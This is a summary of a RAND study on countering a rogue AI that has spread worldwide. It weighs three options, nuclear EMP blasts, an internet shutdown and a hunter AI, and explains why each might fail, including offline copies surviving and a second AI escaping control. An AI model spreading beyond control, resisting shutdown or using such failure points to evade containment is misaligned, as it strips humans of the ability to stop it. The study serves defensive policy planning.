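If other countries refused to help, the United States might consider acting alone against an AI system that had already spread around the world and threatened humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research organization RAND, examines three ways to do this and finds none reliable.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere or in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. The pulse is close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need roughly:

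150,000,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, many chips might survive. At its peak the pulse could induce 500 volts in a centimeter of wire, enough to destroy small components, but a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and data centers are often built much like this. The explosions would probably do more damage to the power grid, on which people depend at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

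The second option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the system to spread and for its copies to work together. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed, and a copy that was already running could keep running offline. A shutdown would also deprive people of much of what they need to coordinate a response.

The third option is to release another AI program to hunt down the uncontrolled one. Vermeer considers this more precise but speculative, since the second program might fail against a capable opponent or get out of control itself.

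Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centers, because they don't have global reach. The study's findings therefore apply to a system that has already spread everywhere. A system confined to a few known sites would be much easier to stop. Vermeer mainly advises preventing such a spread and agreeing on plans with other countries before a crisis, because acting alone at short notice is risky and would probably not be enough.
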